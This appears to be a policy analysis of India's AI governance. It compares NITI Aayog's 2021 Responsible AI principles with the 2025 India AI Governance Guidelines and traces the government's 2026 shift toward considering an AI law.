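NITI Aayog derived its principles from the Constitution. The *India AI Governance Guidelines* mention constitutional provisions only as one part of existing law. They make trust the foundational principle, on the grounds that adoption will stagnate without it.

People can trust a system that violates constitutional rights. Suppose the food software works well for most residents of a state but wrongly refuses a few hundred migrant families. Most residents might trust it because they would never encounter the errors. The refusals would still conflict with NITI Aayog's equality principle, which does not depend on how many people notice.

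MeitY's committee also added to the Reserve Bank's version of People First that AI systems should "reflect the value systems of the people" they serve. Read literally, this is close to the opposite of constitutional morality, under which the Constitution's values prevail over popular ones, though the committee may have meant only that AI should suit Indian users. The Fairness and Equity sutra offers some protection against popular prejudice, since under it, developers should not discriminate against anyone, including people from marginalised communities.

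The Guidelines also drop Part 1's list of protected characteristics, which included religion and caste. An annex lists four statutes to show that existing law can deal with discrimination by AI recruitment tools. These cover disability, transgender people, wages, and atrocities against Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, the official terms for historically disadvantaged groups. None contains a general ban on religious discrimination by private employers.

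The change of foundation does not reduce anyone's constitutional rights, and Article 14 still binds a state welfare department. But the department no longer has national guidance explaining what Article 14 might require of its software.

### Audit becomes one option among several

Part 1 called for audits under both its accountability and transparency principles. None of the sutras mentions audits, but the *India AI Governance Guidelines* list third-party audits as one way to support voluntary compliance, alongside self-certification and monitoring by competitors and civil society. The Guidelines also call for companies to publish transparency reports, but allow them to submit sensitive or proprietary ones to regulators confidentially. The January draft similarly included voluntary commitments, such as peer review by qualified outsiders.

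The 2021 papers were also voluntary, so the 2025 Guidelines did not release any company from a legal duty. But a company could now follow all seven sutras as written without letting an outsider examine its system.

A Reserve Bank of India survey suggests that few institutions carry out these checks by choice. The bank's supervision department surveyed 612 banks and other financial institutions in early 2025 and found that 127 were using or developing AI. Of those, 14% conducted regular audits and 18% kept audit logs. About 35% checked for bias and fairness, but only during development. NITI Aayog had published its self-assessment guide four years earlier. In a separate Reserve Bank survey, 85% of respondents said they needed a regulatory framework.

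### Privacy and innovation

Privacy was a principle in Part 1 and in the January draft, but it is not one of the sutras. One possible reason is that India had a data protection law by then, the DPDP Act, which the Guidelines cite as addressing the use of personal data without consent. The Guidelines also recommend privacy as a voluntary measure and encourage privacy-preserving technology.

However, the committee treats parts of that law as unsettled. It questions whether limits on collecting and reusing data are compatible with modern AI, and asks how far the exemptions for public data and research should extend. It recommends considering amending data protection law "to encourage innovation", but also suggests a new right for people to move their data between services. A separate privacy principle would have given the government a standard for judging such amendments.

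The sutra "Innovation over Restraint" is the clearest departure from the 2021 papers. It says that responsible innovation should take priority over "cautionary restraint", all other things being equal. Because of that condition, it does not contradict Part 2's rule that duties should increase with the potential for harm. In practice, it matters most when a system's risk is unknown. For such cases, NITI Aayog proposed a controlled deployment or a sandbox. The Guidelines also recommend sandboxes, but they advise regulators to give priority to "real and present harm" or threats to life, livelihood or well-being, and to avoid mandatory approvals unless necessary. The permission requirement of March 2024 would have been difficult to justify under that advice.

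A news report on LexisNexis describes the same shift, from minimising risk in the earlier framework to promoting innovation with guardrails. In it, Ravindran says the committee avoided the word "regulation" because "we don't want it to be viewed as something that throttles AI adoption".

### What remains of Part 2

The methods of Part 2 survive better than the principles of Part 1. The *India AI Governance Guidelines* leave enforcement to sectoral regulators and recommend stronger safeguards for high-risk uses in fields such as health and finance. For low-risk uses, transparency reports and a way to complain may be enough. The Guidelines also recommend that complaint systems work in several languages and that people be able to use them without fear of retaliation.

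The committee also takes up a problem NITI Aayog had identified with Indian data. It recommends standard, representative datasets that developers can use to test whether their systems are fair in India.

These similarities do not prove influence. Britain also relies on sectoral regulators, and the European Union grades duties by risk, as the committee notes in its survey of foreign approaches. Part 2's more distinctive idea was to spread responsible AI through conditions in government tenders. The Guidelines recommend training officials to manage AI procurement, but do not propose such conditions.

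### What the references show

The Guidelines cite one NITI Aayog publication, an August 2020 paper on the Data Empowerment and Protection Architecture, a system for sharing personal data with consent. The 2021 papers appear neither in the references nor in an annex on voluntary frameworks, which gives a NASSCOM playbook for developers as the example of "Responsible AI Principles". The preface credits the Prime Minister with the vision of "AI for All", the slogan of NITI Aayog's 2018 strategy.

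According to the report carried by LexisNexis, the final text "strips away much of the previous work" by NITI Aayog and the OECD on which the earlier draft was based. The references and the new list of principles support this claim for NITI Aayog. It is less true of the OECD, whose definition of an AI incident is still in the Guidelines.

The committee probably knew the 2021 principles and preferred the Reserve Bank's. Ravindran had contributed to NITI Aayog's papers, and two other members, former NASSCOM president Ghosh and Amlan Mohanty, were NITI Aayog fellows. Their fellowships do not show that either of them worked on the 2021 papers.

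### From an independent council to a government group

NITI Aayog had proposed an independent Council for Ethics and Technology to advise the government. Later proposals moved this work inside the government.

| Proposed body | Members | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Council for Ethics and Technology (2021) | Computer scientists, lawyers, social scientists, civil society, industry, and specialists in the environment and security | Independent advice |
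| Inter-Ministerial AI Coordination Committee (January 2025) | Officials, plus experts from industry and academia | Coordination across government |
| AI Governance Group (November 2025) | Ministries, regulators, NITI Aayog and the Principal Scientific Adviser, who chairs it | Overall policy and coordination |
| Technology and Policy Expert Committee (November 2025) | Experts in technology, law, public administration and national security, chosen by MeitY | Advice to the AI Governance Group |

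The subcommittee's version was intermediate. Storyboard18's *MeitY releases AI governance guidelines report* describes a permanent body to coordinate the authorities involved in AI, and Rishikaa and Singh note that it would have included people from outside government. The final text lists only public bodies as suggested members of the main group and places outside experts on the supporting committee.

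The AI Governance Group would probably be more powerful than the Council. Its members run ministries and regulators, so they could carry out what they agreed, whereas ministers could have ignored the Council. But the Group would be poorly placed to criticise the government's own use of AI. One suggested member, the Ministry of Home Affairs, is responsible for internal security, and police facial recognition was among the uses that worried NITI Aayog's critics. The expert committee would not solve this problem, because MeitY would appoint it and the suggested fields of expertise do not include social science or civil society.

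NITI Aayog would have a seat on the Group, which would give it a continuing role in AI policy even though its principles have gone. In February 2026, the Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026) still listed the Group and its expert committee as recommendations. The coordinating body the government formed in 2026 is called AIGEG.

### Which principles do others use?

NITI Aayog had hoped that sectoral regulators would apply a common set of principles in their own fields. The Reserve Bank was a good candidate to do this because it had given input on the 2021 papers. Instead, its committee wrote a new list of principles, which MeitY then extended from finance to the whole economy.

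Some lawyers still treat the older principles as current. The Indian law firm Fox Mandal includes both 2021 papers and the 2022 paper on facial recognition among the frameworks that provide India's foundational principles for responsible AI.

The government's own summaries no longer mention NITI Aayog's principles. The Press Information Bureau restates the seven sutras and, under the heading "Policy Foundations for Responsible AI", lists the IndiaAI Mission, the IT Rules, the DPDP Act and new rules on AI-generated content. It still calls NITI Aayog the "anchor institution" for India's national AI strategy.

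## Why has India relied on principles instead of an AI law, and is that changing?

The 2021 papers and the 2025 Guidelines start from different principles but similarly recommend applying existing laws first and writing new ones if those prove inadequate. The government mostly followed this approach until mid-2026, when officials began to say that India might need an AI law. By early December they had not published a draft.

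### The case for waiting

MeitY's drafting committee concluded in the *India AI Governance Guidelines* that India did not need a separate AI law "at this stage", given its assessment of the risks. It argued mainly that existing laws already cover many harms. For example, a company that exaggerates what its AI health device can do risks action under the Consumer Protection Act 2019, which lets a central authority order corrective advertising or impose penalties.

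The committee also wanted AI to spread quickly. It expected productivity gains and new jobs, and pointed to services that let people use AI by voice in Indian languages. It feared that burdensome rules would hold back an industry at a "nascent stage". But the committee's first sutra is that adoption will stagnate without trust. If that is right, clear legal protection could speed up adoption as well as slow it down, and the committee gave no evidence on which effect would be larger.

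Another concern was that India might lack the capacity to enforce an ambitious AI law. It has no lead regulator for emerging technologies, and the committee found that officials often lack the technical knowledge to evaluate the AI they buy. This shortage also weakens the case for relying on existing laws, because a consumer authority needs much the same expertise to apply a 2019 law to an opaque model.

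Finally, the committee saw voluntary measures as a first stage. Companies would adopt codes and standards, encouraged by government certification, access to sandboxes and technical help. Regulators would learn from the results and could then make some of the measures mandatory minimum requirements. This is a reasonable way to write rules for a technology that regulators don't yet understand well. Its weakness is that the committee set no test for when measures should become mandatory, saying only that this may happen "as the industry matures".

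None of this rules out legislation. The committee's action plan starts with a review of gaps in the law, moves on to amendments and ends with new laws for emerging risks. Some amendments would loosen the rules. For example, Indian copyright law allows only limited copying for private, non-commercial research, but the committee favoured an exception that would let developers train models on protected works, with some safeguards for copyright owners.

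### A deepfake scam under existing law

The committee cites deepfake impersonation as one example of a harm that existing law can handle. Suppose a fraudster uses AI to make a video of a well-known banker recommending a fake investment and posts it on social media, and viewers send money.

| Who | Laws the Guidelines list | What remains difficult |
|---|---|---|
| The fraudster | Section 66D of the IT Act, on cheating by impersonation with a computer; the criminal code's provisions on impersonation, forgery and defamation | Finding the fraudster |
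| The platform | Section 79 of the IT Act and the IT Rules, which require due diligence and the removal of unlawful content | Acting before viewers lose money |
| The developer of the AI tool | The IT Act, but its categories do not clearly fit | Establishing what the developer had to do |

Of the three, the law is clearest about the fraudster and least clear about the developer, who may be the easiest to identify and could have built a watermark into every video. Section 79 protects an "intermediary" from liability for other people's content, provided it does not start the transmission, choose the recipient or modify the material. The committee thought many systems that generate content would fall outside this protection.

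A developer who lost the protection would be liable only if a victim could prove that the developer had broken a duty imposed by law. The committee accepted that the IT Act, which is more than two decades old, needs amending to define the roles of developers, deployers and users and how liability applies to them.

Other gaps are wider. The statutes that the committee lists for biased hiring do not generally stop private employers from discriminating by religion, and the DPDP Act, which it cites against the use of personal data without consent, is not yet fully in force. The committee also identified a gap in the law against prenatal sex selection, because someone could misuse an AI model that reads medical scans to determine the sex of a foetus. It called for an "urgent" review of the relevant laws to find more such gaps.

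### The official position, 2023 to 2025

In April 2023 Vaishnaw told the Lok Sabha, the lower house of Parliament, that the government was "not considering bringing a law" on AI. In the same written reply, Deccan Herald reported, he acknowledged ethical concerns and risks and noted that NITI Aayog had published "a series of papers on the subject of Responsible AI for All".

The minister cited the series as part of the government's response to AI risks while declining to legislate, which is direct evidence that the government used NITI Aayog's work. However, he did not adopt any particular principle, and the papers did not support ruling out regulation. Part 2 had recommended that the government consider making responsible practices mandatory for high-risk systems.

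MeitY also made an economic case in the reply, saying it expected AI to have a "kinetic effect" on entrepreneurship and business, according to IANS's *Not considering law to regulate AI growth in country* (2023).

Two months later, MeitY indicated that it would regulate AI through the Digital India Act, a planned replacement for the IT Act. PTI's *Why India can afford to wait and watch before regulating AI* (2023) described this as a U-turn and argued against rushing because a comprehensive law might quickly become outdated. India still relied on the IT Act in 2026.

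The Telecom Regulatory Authority of India (TRAI) made a much more ambitious proposal in July 2023. The telecommunications department had asked it in 2019 how AI could improve matters such as service quality and network security. TRAI decided that it could not treat telecoms in isolation and recommended a framework for the whole economy. TRAI's *E-Newsletter August 2023* (2023) sets out the main elements:

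- An independent statutory body, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Authority of India, would write regulations and define the principles of responsible AI.
- Government, industry, academics and other experts would advise it through a separate body.
- The authority would classify uses of AI by risk, with legally binding obligations for high-risk uses that directly affect people.

TRAI agreed with Part 2 that duties should depend on how AI is used and the risk of that use, but it wanted a single authority with legal powers. NITI Aayog had wanted an advisory council and left supervision to sectoral regulators "for the time being". The government did not adopt TRAI's proposal in the 2025 Guidelines.

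MeitY's most interventionist step, the permission requirement of March 2024, lasted two weeks. That December, a member of the Rajya Sabha, the upper house, asked whether the government planned an AI law and, if not, why not. The official reply, MeitY's *Laws for Regulation of Use of AI* (2024), answers neither question directly. Vaishnaw named hallucination, bias, misinformation and deepfakes as challenges, then pointed to the IT Rules, the DPDP Act and an advisory group working on an AI framework. The Rules and the Act offer little protection against a biased decision based on accurate records.

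The government repeated its position after releasing the Guidelines. On 19 December 2025 it told the Rajya Sabha that a single law covering all sectors was not necessary at that stage, according to EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026).

### Binding rules on AI-generated content

Deepfakes are the main exception to India's reliance on voluntary measures. In February 2026 the government amended the IT Rules to require labels on deepfakes. *From Guidelines to Law* (Pattanaik, 2026), an opinion article in the Review of Democracy, calls the amendments India's first binding rules specific to AI.

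A platform that ignores the labelling duty risks losing its safe harbour, as with other duties under the IT Rules. MeitY had asked platforms for labels in its March 2024 advisories, so the request became a legal duty in about two years. The Guidelines describe roughly this path for voluntary measures in general. The rules also fit the idea of light-touch regulation, since they address one specific harm.

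This method would be hard to extend to other uses of AI. It relies on the threat of losing safe harbour, which protects companies from liability for content their users post. That threat means little to a bank that scores loan applicants or a welfare department that checks eligibility, because neither needs the protection. MeitY could therefore act against deepfakes without going to Parliament, but would need a different law to require fairness tests for a credit model.

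Labels also have technical limits. The drafting committee warned that malicious users can get around watermarks and similar tools, and that tracing where content came from can threaten people's privacy. Fraudsters have a reason to remove labels from fake videos, so labelling probably works best with honest users and platforms that do their own checks.

Pattanaik objects to how the government makes such rules. A single ministry issues them under an old statute and Parliament never votes on them, so they are as easy to reverse as to introduce. He gives the March 2024 permission requirement as an example. Supporters of the current approach can answer that speed is an advantage when the technology changes every few months, but that argument better supports letting a ministry set technical standards than letting it decide what rights people have.

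### Enforcement, remedies and the state

Critics doubt that voluntary rules can hold anyone to account. Pattanaik cites the Global Index on Responsible AI, which found that most countries in the Global South have only "soft law" on AI. Such frameworks can set a direction but cannot create binding rights. The low rate of audits in the Reserve Bank's 2025 survey supports him.

The drafting committee replied that companies respond to other kinds of pressure. It suggested transparency reports, outside monitoring, and hearings where parliamentary committees would question firms about their promises. It also wanted MeitY and other bodies to enforce existing laws promptly, and it wanted an official circular listing the laws that apply to AI. The committee accepted that binding enforcement might have to follow. Public pressure probably works better on a famous chatbot company than on a small, little-known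 supplier of recruitment software.

A second complaint is that, to get a remedy, someone harmed by an AI system has to work out which of several statutes applies, which company is responsible and who will hear the case. The committee recommended that the government make complaint systems mandatory and divide liability according to each company's function, the risk and the care it took. These proposals would help, but they are not binding. The committee's planned database of AI incidents would help policymakers learn from failures but would not compensate anyone.

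The most serious criticism is about the government's own use of AI, which the labelling rules do not address. Pattanaik describes Samagra Vedika, a platform the state of Telangana used to check welfare eligibility. It confused a widow's late husband, a rickshaw puller, with a man of a similar name who owned a car, and her family lost its subsidised rice. Thousands of families lost benefits and had to prove that they were poor enough to qualify. According to Pattanaik, nobody explained the decision to the widow, and no law required an official to review it.

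The widow could in principle have argued in court that the decision was arbitrary and violated Article 14 of the Constitution, but a lawsuit is a poor remedy for a family that needs food this month. An AI law could require the human review that Part 1 recommends. It could also require the department to give reasons and to test the system for wrongful matches before cutting anyone off.

So far, the government has responded by trying to improve administration. The Guidelines propose training for officials, and in October 2026 Vaishnaw said the government would draw up a list of approved companies that could bid for AI projects in central and state departments, with the aim of making use safe and clearly defined (Aryan, 2026, *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within 30 days, says Vaishnaw*). This resembles Part 2's plan to promote responsible AI through procurement, but approving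 a supplier does not give a wrongly excluded family any right against the department.

### The shift in 2026

The first sign of change came from the Artificial Intelligence Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG), the government's new coordinating body. In April 2026, *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies* (Aryan, 2026) reported that senior officials expected the group to push for a "unified legal framework". It would cover all companies offering AI in India, including developers of language models and chatbots, set boundaries for their products, and provide sandboxes. One official said existing rules for internet companies did not address the different challenges of AI.

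The report relies on unnamed officials' accounts of what they expected AIGEG to do, and a "legal framework" could mean a new act, amendments to an existing act, or rules under one. Even so, the plan differed from the Guidelines, which say that India should generally regulate the applications of AI rather than the underlying technology. A framework for language model developers would come closer to regulating the technology.

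On 3 July, S. Krishnan, the top civil servant at MeitY, said that rules under existing laws had dealt with the first concerns about AI, but that "we may need to make a new law". He had signed the foreword to the Guidelines eight months earlier. Kumar (2026), in *Govt weighs new AI law as evolving technology raises fresh concerns*, reported that Krishnan gave no timetable and said the discussion had only begun.

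Later that month, Krishnan pointed out that the United States, once the loudest opponent of AI regulation, was now regulating access to some of the most advanced models. He wanted safeguards that AI platforms "must follow" but that would not stifle innovation, and he expected them to take time to design, according to IANS's *India working on balanced AI regulatory framework with safeguards, innovation in focus* (2026). The agency also reported that India did not intend to copy either the European Union's AI Act or the lighter approach the United States had first taken.

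That leaves a wide range of options. The Guidelines' survey of other countries includes South Korea's AI law, which focuses on high-impact systems and provides for fines, and Japan's, which sets up a strategy centre and relies on voluntary compliance. A law like Japan's would impose few new duties on Indian companies.

On 8 October Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper within 30 days. He wanted it to focus on safety, and also mentioned deepfakes, skills and making sure AI leaves no one behind. Free Press Journal's *Govt Plans To Release Consultation Paper On AI Regulation Within A Month* adds psychological risks. Vaishnaw insisted a law alone could not govern AI and called for a "techno-legal" approach, in which technical tools such as content labels would help enforce the rules. He also said industry would have to take primary responsibility for dealing with the risks, according to IANS's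 *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026).

On 23 October he went further, telling a conference in New Delhi that AI's risks now warranted a law and additional regulation. EconoTimes noted that he did not explain what had changed the government's position or set out any draft obligations. The Malayalam-language newspaper Mathrubhumi (2026) also reported that consultations on legislation would start in the coming weeks.

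MeitY did not publish the consultation paper within the 30 days. On 6 December, Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026) reported that the ministry attributed the delay to developments in advanced AI. The reason is plausible, because the most capable models had changed so much during the year. It also shows a problem with waiting for the right moment to legislate, since the technology will probably keep changing while MeitY finishes the paper.

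| Question | What officials have said | Still open on 6 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Will India have an AI law? | Vaishnaw says the risks warrant one | No published bill or consultation paper |
| What would it require? | Safeguards for AI platforms, with a focus on safety and deepfakes | The actual duties and penalties |
| Whom would it bind? | All companies offering AI in India, according to unnamed officials | Whether it would also bind government departments |
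| Who would enforce it? | AIGEG may promote a legal framework | Whether sectoral regulators or a new authority would enforce it |
| Would duties depend on risk? | The framework may include sandboxes | Which uses or models would count as high-risk |

### Would a law break with the 2021 papers?

An AI law would not in itself contradict NITI Aayog's advice, because Part 2 left room for legislation once AI had matured in regulated or high-risk areas. A law that required testing, explanations and human review for systems that decide on loans, medical care or welfare would follow that advice closely. It could also leave supervision to the Reserve Bank and other sectoral regulators, as NITI Aayog preferred.

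A law aimed at the most advanced models would be a bigger departure from NITI Aayog's approach. NITI Aayog confined its proposals to narrow AI and based duties on how people use a system. A general-purpose model has thousands of possible uses, and some of its risks, such as help with cyberattacks, arise before anyone deploys it for a particular purpose. The 2021 papers contain little guidance on such models beyond controlled deployment when the risks are unclear. The officials' reasons for reconsidering (new threats, deepfakes and changes in foreign policy) also have no obvious connection to NITI Aayog's work.

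How India regulates the government's own use of AI would be a better test of continuity with NITI Aayog's papers than whether it passes an AI law. NITI Aayog's constitutional argument applied mainly to the government, and many of its proposals concerned public systems. A law that regulated chatbot companies but exempted welfare departments and the police would leave out much of what the 2021 papers were about.
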